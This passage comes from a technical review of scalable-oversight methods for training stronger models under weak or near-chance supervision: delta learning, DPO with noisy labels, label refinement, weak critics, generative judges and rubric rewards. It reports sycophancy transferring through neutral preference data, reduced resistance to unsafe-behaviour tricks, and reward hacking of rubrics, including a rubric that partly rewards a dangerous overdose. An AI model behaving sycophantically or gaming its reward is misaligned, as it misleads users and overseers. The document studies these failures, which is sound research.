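where α₀ is the student's cosine with the truth, s is the part of the student's weights (again scaled to length 1) that is perpendicular to the truth, and v is the same part of θ_c − θ_r. The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student improves. The second is the harm done when the teachers' difference reinforces the student's existing errors.

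Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the second term is usually small if the teachers' errors are random. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to satisfy the condition. Their formula gives about 16,000 dimensions for the near-chance teachers above, and making the gap ten times smaller multiplies the number required by a hundred. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are hardly independent.

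Training must also use fresh questions at every step, batches that grow with the number of dimensions, a small learning rate and a suitable stopping point. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up using the difference between the teachers as its own rule, which is right only about 52% of the time in the near-chance example.

The gain at the best stopping point can also be tiny. If the teachers' errors are perpendicular to the student's, the near-chance teachers raise the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.02%, and the teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy raise it only to about 80.2%. More pairs of teachers would increase the gain if their errors pointed in other directions. Sun and colleagues found a similar improvement in language models when they trained on three pairs separately and merged the updates. The student's average rose from 72.5 to 79.3, compared with 77.2 for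 the best single pair.

### Knowing which source is better

The preferences in Geng and colleagues' main experiment, which always favored the larger model's answer, were far from chance. GPT-4o judged the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models and preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's preferences instead gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from always preferring the larger model.

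GPT-4o can be wrong too, so Sun and colleagues checked the size rule against known answers. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct, it came from the larger model in 66% to 67% of the reasoning pairs and 84.5% to 89.1% of the search pairs. This check covered only 18% to 24% of all pairs, because in most of the others both answers were wrong. The rate for reasoning pairs is closer to chance than GPT-4o's agreement rate, but still well above 51%.

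The trainer needs to find out which source is better only once for the whole dataset, and even an overseer near chance might be able to determine this. Suppose that, when exactly one of two answers is right, the better source wrote the right answer 80% of the time, and the overseer identifies the right answer 51% of the time. The overseer then picks the better source's answer in 50.6% of these pairs. If the overseer's errors are independent, about 19,000 such comparisons are enough to identify the better source with 95% reliability. The trainer can then label any number of new pairs with 80% accuracy without asking the overseer again. For the two near-chance teachers, the same procedure would take about 1.7 million comparisons. If the overseer's errors aren't independent, for instance because long answers seem better, the procedure may reliably select the source that writes longer answers.

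Model size can't always replace such tests. It failed in the ZeroSearch case, and it often fails across model families, where a newer small model can beat an older large one. Geng and colleagues suggest two other ways to create pairs with a known order, either by deliberately damaging an answer or by having a person lightly improve one. Leike also proposes inserting flaws into answers, but to measure accuracy rather than to train.

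### Whatever else differs

A student trained on one pair of models can learn any difference between them, useful or not. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put this in a formula. If the chosen model uses some stylistic feature in a share p_c of its answers and the rejected model in a share p_r, then a guess based on that feature alone identifies the chosen answer with probability

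1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

More data doesn't reduce this. If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points identify the chosen answer 70% of the time. By the same formula, correctness identifies it only 51.6% of the time for the near-chance teachers, so a student trained on their answers would get a much stronger signal from formatting than from correctness.

Curci and colleagues regenerated an existing preference dataset, using one pair of models for each version. Training on the original data, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, raised a 1B student's average score by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. A simple classifier that used only formatting ranked chosen mathematics answers above rejected ones 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. Curci and colleagues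 didn't test directly whether formatting caused the poor results, but three of four students did better when the answers came from nine models, still without a judge, than when they came from a single pair.

This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, perhaps because the answer pairs differed. In Curci and colleagues' first dataset, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, so length was an easy shortcut. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average.

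Other differences between the models are harder to see in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7B Olmo 3 model, preference tuning raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Training on only the pairs from one large and one small model raised it to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Yet Blank and colleagues found no example of this behaviour in the data, so an overseer inspecting the pairs one at a time would have found nothing to object to.

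Safety can decline in the same way. Geng and colleagues' student resisted 90.1% of attempts to trick it into unsafe behaviour before training on the 3B and 1.5B models' answers, and 74.7% afterwards. The 3B model was itself easier to trick than the 1.5B model. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the student's resistance, to 79.1%, so the prompts probably explain part of the drop.

### When the comparisons are unreliable

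Geng and colleagues' student model had already learned from good demonstrations, and its preference labels came from a fairly accurate rule. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) removed both advantages in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. A small model wrote the demonstrations, and a larger student learned to imitate them. The student then wrote pairs of answers, a classifier built from the same small model chose between them, and DPO trained the student on those choices. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

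Students trained to imitate small models surpassed those models but remained well below students trained on correct demonstrations. Further training with DPO added little or nothing. When a 2B model supervised a 7B student in mathematics, accuracy fell from 35.9% after one round of DPO to 34.1% after four. DPO improved a student that had learned from the same poor demonstrations when the comparisons were perfectly accurate.

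Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation. Early in training, fitting the comparisons improves the student's answers. Later, the student increasingly fits the overseer's mistakes, and its answers get worse. A large β limits this by keeping the student close to its starting point. In the experiments, a small β worked best with perfect comparisons, but unreliable comparisons helped only when β was large and did harm when it was small. However, a large β also prevents the student from changing enough to lose errors it has learned from bad demonstrations.

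One round of DPO on the 15% of comparisons in which the small model was most confident gave 36% accuracy, compared with 32% with all of them. Versions of DPO designed for noisy labels did not solve the problem. They assume random errors, whereas the small model's errors were systematic. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports better results from adjusting only the comparisons that the trained model contradicts, but its tests used 10% to 30% flipped labels, far below the 50% at which labels are no better than chance.

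### Repairing the examples instead

Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half by imitation.
3. Have each model answer the questions in the half it was not trained on, so that it can't simply repeat a memorised mistake.
4. Ask the overseer to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
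5. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to a limit (15% of the dataset in most of the experiments), starting with the most confident comparisons.

A fresh copy of the pretrained model then learns from the repaired dataset. Because each round starts from the pretrained model, the new student can change a great deal without keeping the previous student's errors.

| Accuracy in mathematics, 2B overseer and 7B student | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
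|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Best DPO variant for noisy labels | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Refinement also beat DPO in the three other combinations of task and models. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without consulting the overseer, performance fell, so the small model's comparisons did contain useful information, even though DPO had not benefited from it.

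Ye and colleagues say that the demonstrations improve as long as the overseer picks the better answer more than half the time. The exact threshold depends on the new answers. Let u be the share of questions on which the new answer is right and the old one wrong, and v the share on which the reverse is true. If the overseer's edge is ε and every preferred answer goes into the dataset, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

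(u − v)/2 + ε(u + v)

The first term is what an overseer who flips a coin would achieve. If the new answers are as good as the old ones, this term is zero and any accuracy above 50% helps, as Ye and colleagues say. But with u = 15% and v = 20%, the overseer has to be right more than 57% of the time for training to help. An overseer near chance contributes little in either case. With u and v both at 20%, an accuracy of 51% adds 0.4 percentage points over a full pass through the data.

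Ye and colleagues tested the method with online workers, who had only one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. The student was a 70B model. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a kind of unmapped woodland, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved the student faster than DPO, which progressed slowly or levelled off, depending on β.

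The results most resembled the simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Ye and colleagues infer that people could still compare these answers fairly well in under a minute, so the study doesn't show what happens when human comparisons approach chance. They suggest competition mathematics or programming as a harder test. All their preference tuning used DPO, so they leave open whether their findings apply to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

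## Critiques and written reasons

Unlike a comparison, which can only pick between existing answers, a critique can point towards one that nobody has written yet. For example, if an overseer rightly objects that a proof skips a case, a stronger student may be able to fill the gap.

Early work used critiques to help people judge. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, trained models to point out faults that human reviewers might miss. In more recent experiments, the weaker party writes the critique. Some experiments give it to a stronger model as advice for revising its answer, and others use it to train an AI judge, in the hope that the judge will prefer the better answer for good reasons.

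### A weak critic and a strong student

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a critic doesn't have to solve a problem or even judge the answer correctly. It only has to suggest a direction that isn't misleading, for instance that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking. They first tested this without any training:

1. The strong model answers a question.
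2. The weak model reads the question and the answer, and writes a critique.
3. The strong model reads all of this and writes a revised answer.

In the main tests, the strong model was the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and the critic was a 3.8-billion-parameter model from the same family. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions. IFEval tests whether an answer follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

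Jin and colleagues also varied the quality of the critiques. For each question, they took one critique and attached it to all of the strong model's first answers. Where such critiques existed, the "best" was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had done the opposite.

| Critique | GPQA, one attempt | GPQA, right at least once in 16 | IFEval, one attempt | IFEval, right at least once in 16 |
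|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 50.51% | 83.84% | 61.61% | 77.82% |
| A new one for each answer | 51.99% | 90.40% | 72.11% | 90.76% |
| Best, reused | 51.52% | 92.42% | 73.81% | 90.94% |
| Random, reused | 51.99% | 87.37% | 71.29% | 88.54% |
| Worst, reused | 51.52% | 83.33% | 68.29% | 87.99% |

With a different pair of models, critiques raised the single-attempt score on 60 AIME competition problems from 71.67% to 75.00%, a gain of two problems. The critic in that pair could solve only 40% of the problems itself.

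On GPQA, the gain at one attempt is about three questions out of 198, and the quality of the critique makes no visible difference. The much larger gain at sixteen attempts is hard to use, because someone has to know which of the sixteen answers is right. The sixteen-attempt score also depends partly on how varied the answers are. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in sixteen tries on 99% of them. A critic could therefore raise this score merely by making the strong model change its answer more often.

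The IFEval gain of 10.5 points at one attempt is more convincing, but some of it probably comes from the chance to revise. Even with the worst critiques, revised answers scored 68.29%, compared with 61.61% for unrevised answers. Jin and colleagues didn't ask the strong model to revise its answers without a critique, so it is unclear how much the critic contributed.

Eight rounds of answer and revision require sixteen answers from the strong model, so the fair comparison is with sixteen plain attempts. In that comparison, revision with critiques still scores higher on GPQA (86.36% against 83.84%) and IFEval (88.05% against 77.82%), but one problem lower on AIME (85.00% against 86.67%).

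### Training the student to do without the critic

The next step was to build the benefit into the strong model. In each round of training, the student writes eight answers to every question, the weak model criticises each one, and the student revises. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

The same model then plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees the critique and the student doesn't. At each position t in the student's first answer y, both assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), and training minimises

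Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

where x is the question, f is the critique, y₍<t₎ is the answer so far and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The student therefore gets a correction at every token instead of one verdict on the whole answer. After each round it makes somewhat different mistakes, and the critic writes new critiques of those.

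On IFEval the student's average accuracy rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and ended at 68.69%. The gain on science questions was less stable. A 4-billion-parameter student was trained on 129 GPQA questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. Its average accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after the sixth pass through the data, then fell to 39.26% by the tenth. The share of questions it got right at least once in eight attempts peaked at 76.86% only after the tenth pass, when most of the gain in average accuracy had gone, so the two headline scores come from different versions of the student.

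The filter is the main obstacle to applying this result to near-chance oversight, because it uses the correct answers. A trainer who has those could reward the student for correct answers directly, and Jin and colleagues don't compare their method with that. A critique also passes the filter's first check whenever the first answer was already right and the revision stays right, even if the critique contributed nothing. So the experiment shows that a student can learn from weak critiques that someone has filtered with trusted answers. On hard problems without trusted answers, the trainer would have to filter the critiques some other way or use them all.

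### How good were the critic's verdicts?

Jin and colleagues present critiquing as easier than judging, but they don't report how often their critics told right answers from wrong ones. That accuracy matters because we could learn little about oversight near chance from a critic whose verdicts were 75% accurate. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, measured both judging and critiquing. Their critics judged whether an answer was correct and suggested improvements, and a second model revised the answer. The critic and the answerer came from the same base model, so the study didn't test a weak model supervising a stronger one.

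The most informative results are for AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The 3-billion-parameter answerer got exactly half of them right, so the verdicts were tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| How the critic learned | Verdict accuracy | Change in the answerer's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating filtered critiques | 61.97% | −3.54 points |
| STaR (imitating its own successful critiques) | 66.13% | +0.39 |
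| Retroformer (reinforcement learning from the revisions) | 58.44% | +1.18 |
| CTRL (a variant of the same idea) | 62.20% | +3.54 |
| Critique-RL (reinforcement learning from verdicts, then from both) | 69.92% | +6.69 |

Two critics with almost identical verdict accuracy, 61.97% and 62.20%, had opposite effects, and the critic with the least accurate verdicts still helped slightly. Verdict accuracy therefore doesn't determine how useful a critique is, much as Jin and colleagues suggest. But each question is worth 0.39 points, so the 1.18-point gain amounts to only three questions, and even the least accurate verdicts had an edge of 0.08.

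The study's other results support the value of verdicts. When Xi and colleagues rewarded critics only for the quality of the revised answer, some became too reluctant to suggest changes and others too eager, because each improved at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but not both. Removing the reward for correct verdicts from the second stage of Critique-RL lowered the accuracy of revised answers on AQuA from 56.7% to 53.5%. When an outside checker identified the wrong answers for the system, every critic became more helpful.

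A little arithmetic explains why. Suppose each question has one right answer and the student gets a share a of them right at first. After reading the critiques, it changes a share t_r of its right answers and a share t_w of its wrong ones, and a changed wrong answer becomes right with probability g. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, so accuracy changes by

(1 − a) t_w g − a t_r

If the critic objects at random and the student always obeys, t_r and t_w are equal, and revision helps only when g is greater than a/(1 − a). For a student that starts at 50% accuracy, g would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, while for one that starts at 10%, g only has to exceed 0.11. So a random critic can help a student that is nearly always wrong. It can help a better student only if the student uses its own judgment to ignore bad advice.

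This may be what happens in Jin and colleagues' experiments, since they describe the critique as helping the strong model use its own knowledge. It also suggests that weak critiques are most promising on open-ended tasks such as IFEval, where many answers are acceptable and changing a good answer doesn't necessarily spoil it.

### People as critics

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Unaided, the participants were right 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Their accuracy rose to 71% after they questioned a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always correct. The chatbot's first answers were right on 75% of the questions, so the participants would have done better by accepting them all.

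The result is more favourable when errors in both directions are counted. The chatbot's first answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and people reached the right answer in 72 of those, or 38%. The overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its correct answers. If half the chatbot's answers were wrong, an overseer with these two rates would be right about 60% of the time. In 40 of the 72 cases, people had caught the chatbot in a contradiction, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. In 20 others, the chatbot had argued for the right answer this time.

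Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that they deferred to it less.

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn from people's way of questioning. They showed GPT-3.5 one participant's conversation at a time, told it to imitate that person's strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions, of which it normally answered 75% correctly. The best conversation raised accuracy to 84.9%, just short of their target of a 10-point improvement. With 192 conversations and only 72 questions, luck alone could produce one result that good.

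Another line of research tries to make the human's task easier by having them check a critique of an answer instead of the answer itself. If a proof is too hard to check, a critique of it may be easier to check because it already identifies the important steps. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested this with 32 graduates on 64 exam questions per task. Some people answered a question. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group read two critiques and did the same.

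In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. Much of this gain comes from pooling several people's work. A vote among five independent answers, which takes about as much effort, was 81.8% accurate. In a harder English exam, critiques of critiques scored 60.9% and a vote among ordinary critiques 60.8%. Across the five tasks, the higher level matched or slightly beat the vote.

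The results were less regular when an AI system wrote the answers and critiques. On difficult mathematics questions, the participants scored 43.8% alone and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 63.3%. The participants scored 68.8% after reading two of the model's answers, 70.3% after reading its critiques, and 65.6% after reading its critiques of critiques. In English, the corresponding scores were 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%. A single question is worth 1.6 points, so these differences could be due to chance, but people who were clearly worse than the model usually ended up scoring a few points higher than the material they read.

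Extra levels of critique did little to improve the accuracy of AI critics that were near chance. When exactly one of two answers was right, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer in 55.5% of cases. It scored 55.7% when one of two critiques was right, and 52.3% one level higher. When both inputs were wrong, it reached the right answer less than 2% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that current models struggle with this kind of critique, although the models they used are now old.

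Critiques quickly lose their value when reviewers invent flaws, as in the earlier found-flaw example, but experts seem to invent few. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The top-rated human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, and the rate for AI reviewers was 6 to 10 percentage points lower. The human reviewers knew their fields, however, and no comparable figure exists for people whose verdicts are no better than chance.

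### Judges that guess correctly

The second use of text addresses a problem with generative reward models, which are AI judges that write a critique of two answers and then name the better one. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge's choice matches the human preference label and 0 when it doesn't. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a choice between two answers is easy to guess. A judge can prefer the right answer for a bad reason, whereas a student who reaches the right number in a long calculation has probably reasoned correctly.

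In one example, a judge correctly prefers the first of two accounts of the French Revolution, but its stated reason is that both are accurate and the first is better organised. The human reviewer preferred the first because the second contains historical mistakes. Training on the preference label alone would reward the judge's mistaken critique.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 20% to 30% of correct preferences come with a flawed critique. In their tests on pairs from HelpSteer3, which includes human critiques, the share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge.

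Rates like these are roughly what guessing would produce. If a judge either knows the better answer or flips a coin, and is right with probability p overall, then a share

(1 − p)/p

of its correct choices are lucky. Gemini's accuracy on these pairs was 82%, which gives 22%. For a judge at 51%, 96% of the correct choices would be lucky, so rewarding them would mostly reinforce whatever critique happened to come before a lucky guess. A reward that also depends on the critique should therefore matter most near chance.

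It is hard to decide which critiques are sound. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tried several automatic methods. When GPT-5 mini was asked directly whether a critique was correct, it agreed with the labels only 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 86% when the model also had a human critique for comparison, extracted the main arguments from both and measured their overlap. The sample is very small. The method also counts a sound critique as flawed if it makes different points from the human's, so the 20% to 30% figure may be too high.

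The reward for training the judge is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the preference is wrong,
- 1 + λR if the preference is right,

where R is 1 if the overlap with the human critique exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, so Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the bonus from the examples that have them. They kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only on the examples with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

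The 7-billion-parameter judge improved on all seven benchmarks, averaging 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the same training without the bonus. (The published table lists an average of 64.8%, but its seven scores don't average to that.) A chatbot trained on this judge's preferences won 52% of comparisons against one trained with a labels-only judge and lost 39%, according to four AI judges.

### Dependence on the label

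A critique receives its bonus only if the judge's preference matches the label. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because wrong preferences almost always came with flawed critiques, and giving the bonus regardless lowered the average from 63.4% to 62.8%. The rule is sensible when labels are reliable, but it discards about half of the good critiques when labels are near chance.

Suppose the labels are right 51% of the time and λ = 1. Without the bonus, a judge that always prefers the better answer earns an average of 0.51, and one that always prefers the worse answer earns 0.49. If the human critiques identify real faults even when the label is a guess, a good judge that finds the same faults earns the bonus whenever the label is right, for an average of 1.02. The bad judge, whose critiques don't match, stays at 0.49, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.53.

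But human critics may defend whichever answer they picked. The good judge then matches them on 51% of the pairs, and the bad judge can match them on the other 49%. The averages become 1.02 and 0.98, both double what they were without the bonus. Whether human critiques can make up for near-chance labels therefore depends on whether people notice real faults in an answer they still prefer, which none of these experiments tested.

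### The same feedback as text and as a number

Critiques might help only because they imply a score. Experimenters can test this by giving one student the critique text and another a numerical score from the same source.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, did this with mathematics and general reasoning. A model wrote answers, and GPT-5-nano supplied both a written review and a score for each. They trained the model to produce an answer given the question and the review that the answer had received. After training, a user puts a favourable review in front of a new question, and the model writes an answer that would deserve it. In symbols, the model learns

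P(answer | question, review) ∝ P₀(answer | question) × P(review | question, answer)

where P₀ is the model before training. In a second stage, the model writes answers to favourable reviews, receives new reviews of what it wrote and trains on those.

The text-trained model effectively tied with the best model trained on scores, averaging 38.7% against 38.4% on five mathematics benchmarks and 47.8% against 47.5% on general reasoning. The model had clearly learned what the reviews meant, since its accuracy on one set of problems was 68.5% when given a favourable review and 17.1% when given a harsh one. Casual reviews, written to resemble an ordinary user's comments, led to scores 2.5 points lower than professional ones did. Reviews that praised brevity made training unstable, because each round of praise made the answers shorter.

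For the first stage, Luo and colleagues used known answers to pick one right and one wrong answer to each question. No human wrote any of the reviews.

In robotics, descriptions in words worked better than the same descriptions reduced to three categories or a single number. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on a few expert demonstrations and many poor ones. A rule-based program described each action, covering the stage of the task, whether the action was good and how to move instead. A language model learned to predict these descriptions from actions, and the robot's controller then learned to choose actions that would fit the expert's description.

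In a task of pushing two blocks to their targets, a simple controller succeeded 47.2% of the time with text, 40.4% with categories and 38.8% with a number. The averages over all eight tasks were 79.2%, 74.2% and 73.3%, compared with 71.8% for imitating the experts alone. Categories sometimes matched or beat text, so part of the benefit comes from describing several aspects of an action separately, which may not require full sentences.

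For this controller, the accuracy of the descriptions mattered more than their detail. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the descriptions in a task that involves putting a lid on a box, the success rate fell from 80.4% to 55.6%, about the same as with no descriptions. Fluent descriptions by the AI model o4-mini did no better, at 55.2%, and agreed with the program on how to move only 19% of the time.

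For human critiques, the closest comparison is Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only preference labels. Instead of one overlap score, their method turns the human critique into a list of points that a good critique should make. A checker marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. If m, u and e are the numbers of each, the critique's score is

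2m / (2m + u + 2e)

so a critique that makes three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 0.67. This score takes the place of R in the reward, and again only judges with the right preference receive it. When all of a judge's attempts at a pair are wrong, the method shows it the list and its own omissions, without revealing the correct preference, and lets it try again.

| Experiment | Feedback reduced to a number | Feedback kept as text or separate points |
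|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, mathematics | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, general reasoning | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, simple controller | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, diffusion controller | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B judge | 66.25% | 69.22% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemma3-12B judge | 67.21% | 70.32% |

The number in the last two rows is the overlap reward of Wang and colleagues. In these runs it hardly improved on preference labels alone, which gave 65.93% for Qwen and 67.44% for Gemma. Keeping the same human critiques as separate points added about three percentage points for both judges.

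The last two rows differ in more than the format of the feedback, because EnGRICH also adds the second try and keeps training the model that writes the lists. Without the second try, the Gemma judge's average was still 69.3%. When Li and colleagues stopped training the list-writing model after its initial training on human critiques, the average fell to 66.7%, below the result for labels alone. The further training uses only preference labels on four-fifths of the data, so the human critiques helped only when combined with many accurate labels.

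### Stated reasons and real ones

People may not know why they prefer an answer, or may not say. Someone who likes a response because it is long and confident can justify the choice by calling it thorough. A judge model trained on such reasons would learn to write respectable critiques while rating long answers higher.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a small test of whether reviews match decisions. An AI system read four reviewers' written critiques of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The actual ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The first reviewer's critique thus seemed to lean towards acceptance, although the rating was a rejection. The reviewer may have left a reason out of the critique or been polite, or the AI system may have read the text too generously. A test on one paper with four reviewers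 is too small to show which explanation is right.

The objection is much weaker when the text guides a revision. If a reviewer dislikes a program for its style but justifies this by naming an input that crashes the program, the crash is still real and the student can fix it. The reviewer's motives matter only if they lead the reviewer to report faults that don't exist. They matter more when the text is used to train a judge, because the judge is supposed to learn what makes one answer better, and the human critique serves as the standard.

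A mismatch between written reasons and verdicts isn't always a bad sign. If the verdicts are at chance, critiques that always agreed with them would imply verdicts that were also at chance. A better test than consistency is to hide the verdicts, have someone else judge the answers from the critiques, and compare those judgments with trusted answers.

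## Partial credit and rubrics

A grader may not know whether a long proof is valid but may still be able to check much of it, such as whether a sum is right or a cited theorem exists. Partial credit keeps these judgments separate instead of combining them into one verdict.

Suppose that half of a set of fifty-step proofs are valid and the other half contain one wrong step each. An overseer judges each step with 90% accuracy, makes independent errors, and accepts a proof only if all fifty steps seem right. The overseer therefore rejects almost every proof, and the verdicts are only 50.2% accurate. Even the best rule based on the number of rejected steps would be only about 57% accurate. The judgments of individual steps are still 90% accurate, but most of the objections are false alarms. In a faulty proof, the overseer rejects nearly six steps on average, and about five of them are sound.

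### Marking the steps

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how poorly a single verdict on a solution describes its individual steps. They sampled 1,000 mathematics solutions from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and judged each step separately. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with the right final answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with the wrong one. Training on the final answer alone reinforces those wrong steps and discourages the correct ones.

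Their alternative uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which a judge scores an answer. GPT-5 writes the criteria for each problem by comparing right and wrong solutions. A judge model links each criterion to a step, and training rewards or penalises only the words in that step, based on how the step compares with the same step in the student model's other attempts. On six mathematics benchmarks, this beat training on one rubric score for the whole answer by 3.57 points for an 8B student and 2.75 points for a 32B one. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The method needs the correct final answers to write the criteria and to compute a separate reward, so it doesn't have to rely on a weak overseer to judge the conclusion.

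### The reward formula

Most rubrics score the whole answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that grade a few broad qualities from those that ask many small yes-or-no questions. For the yes-or-no kind, let g_j be 1 if the judge finds that criterion j holds and 0 if not, and let w_j be its weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

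R = [ Σ_{w_j>0} w_j g_j + Σ_{w_j<0} |w_j| (1 − g_j) ] / Σ_j |w_j|

An answer earns credit for every desired feature it has and every listed fault it avoids, and R always lies between 0 and 1. Some versions subtract points for faults instead.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points each for the calculation and the safe dose, 4 for explaining the partial correction, 3 for showing the working and the adjustment, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting one of the test results. A criterion with weight −1 covers giving the full amount without mentioning the risk. Under the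 formula above, an answer that recommends all 780 units, about five times the safe dose, without a warning can still earn 10 of the 23 points, or 0.43.

Physicians, other specialists or language models may write the criteria, but a language model almost always applies them, because training needs scores for many thousands of answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead learn the criteria from human comparisons. One model writes a rubric, another uses it to choose between two answers, and both receive a reward when the choice matches the human one. This improved average performance on reward-model benchmarks by 4.7%. If the human comparisons were close to random, however, the rubric writer's reward would depend mostly on luck.

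### Rubrics against a single score or verdict

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7B model with different rewards to test whether rubrics improve training. They used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and kept 1,000 conversations for testing. In every version below, the judge gave each answer one score from 1 to 10.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | Student's score on HealthBench |
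|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and the physicians' rubrics did about as well as the best model-written ones. A reference answer alone gave most of the same benefit. HealthBench also favours rubrics somewhat, because it scores answers with them. On GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions, a model trained with science rubrics did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than one trained on a plain 1-to-10 score.

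The student received a single number per answer in all five versions, so the rubric helped by making that number better. Gunjal and colleagues also tried adding up separate verdicts on the criteria, but this did worse overall than letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one score.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, compared rubrics with right-or-wrong rewards for questions about images. Their rubrics cover details and reasoning as well as the final answer, and some criteria allow half credit. Models trained with rubrics on three different training sets averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for models trained with right-or-wrong rewards. The model averaged 73.5 before this training.

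Partial credit may help partly because it separates answers that would all fail. Reinforcement learning often rewards each answer relative to the student's other answers to the same question, so the student learns nothing from a group that all get the same reward. For G answers that each succeed with probability p, a right-or-wrong reward is the same for the whole group with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

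which is 43% when p = 0.1 and G = 8.

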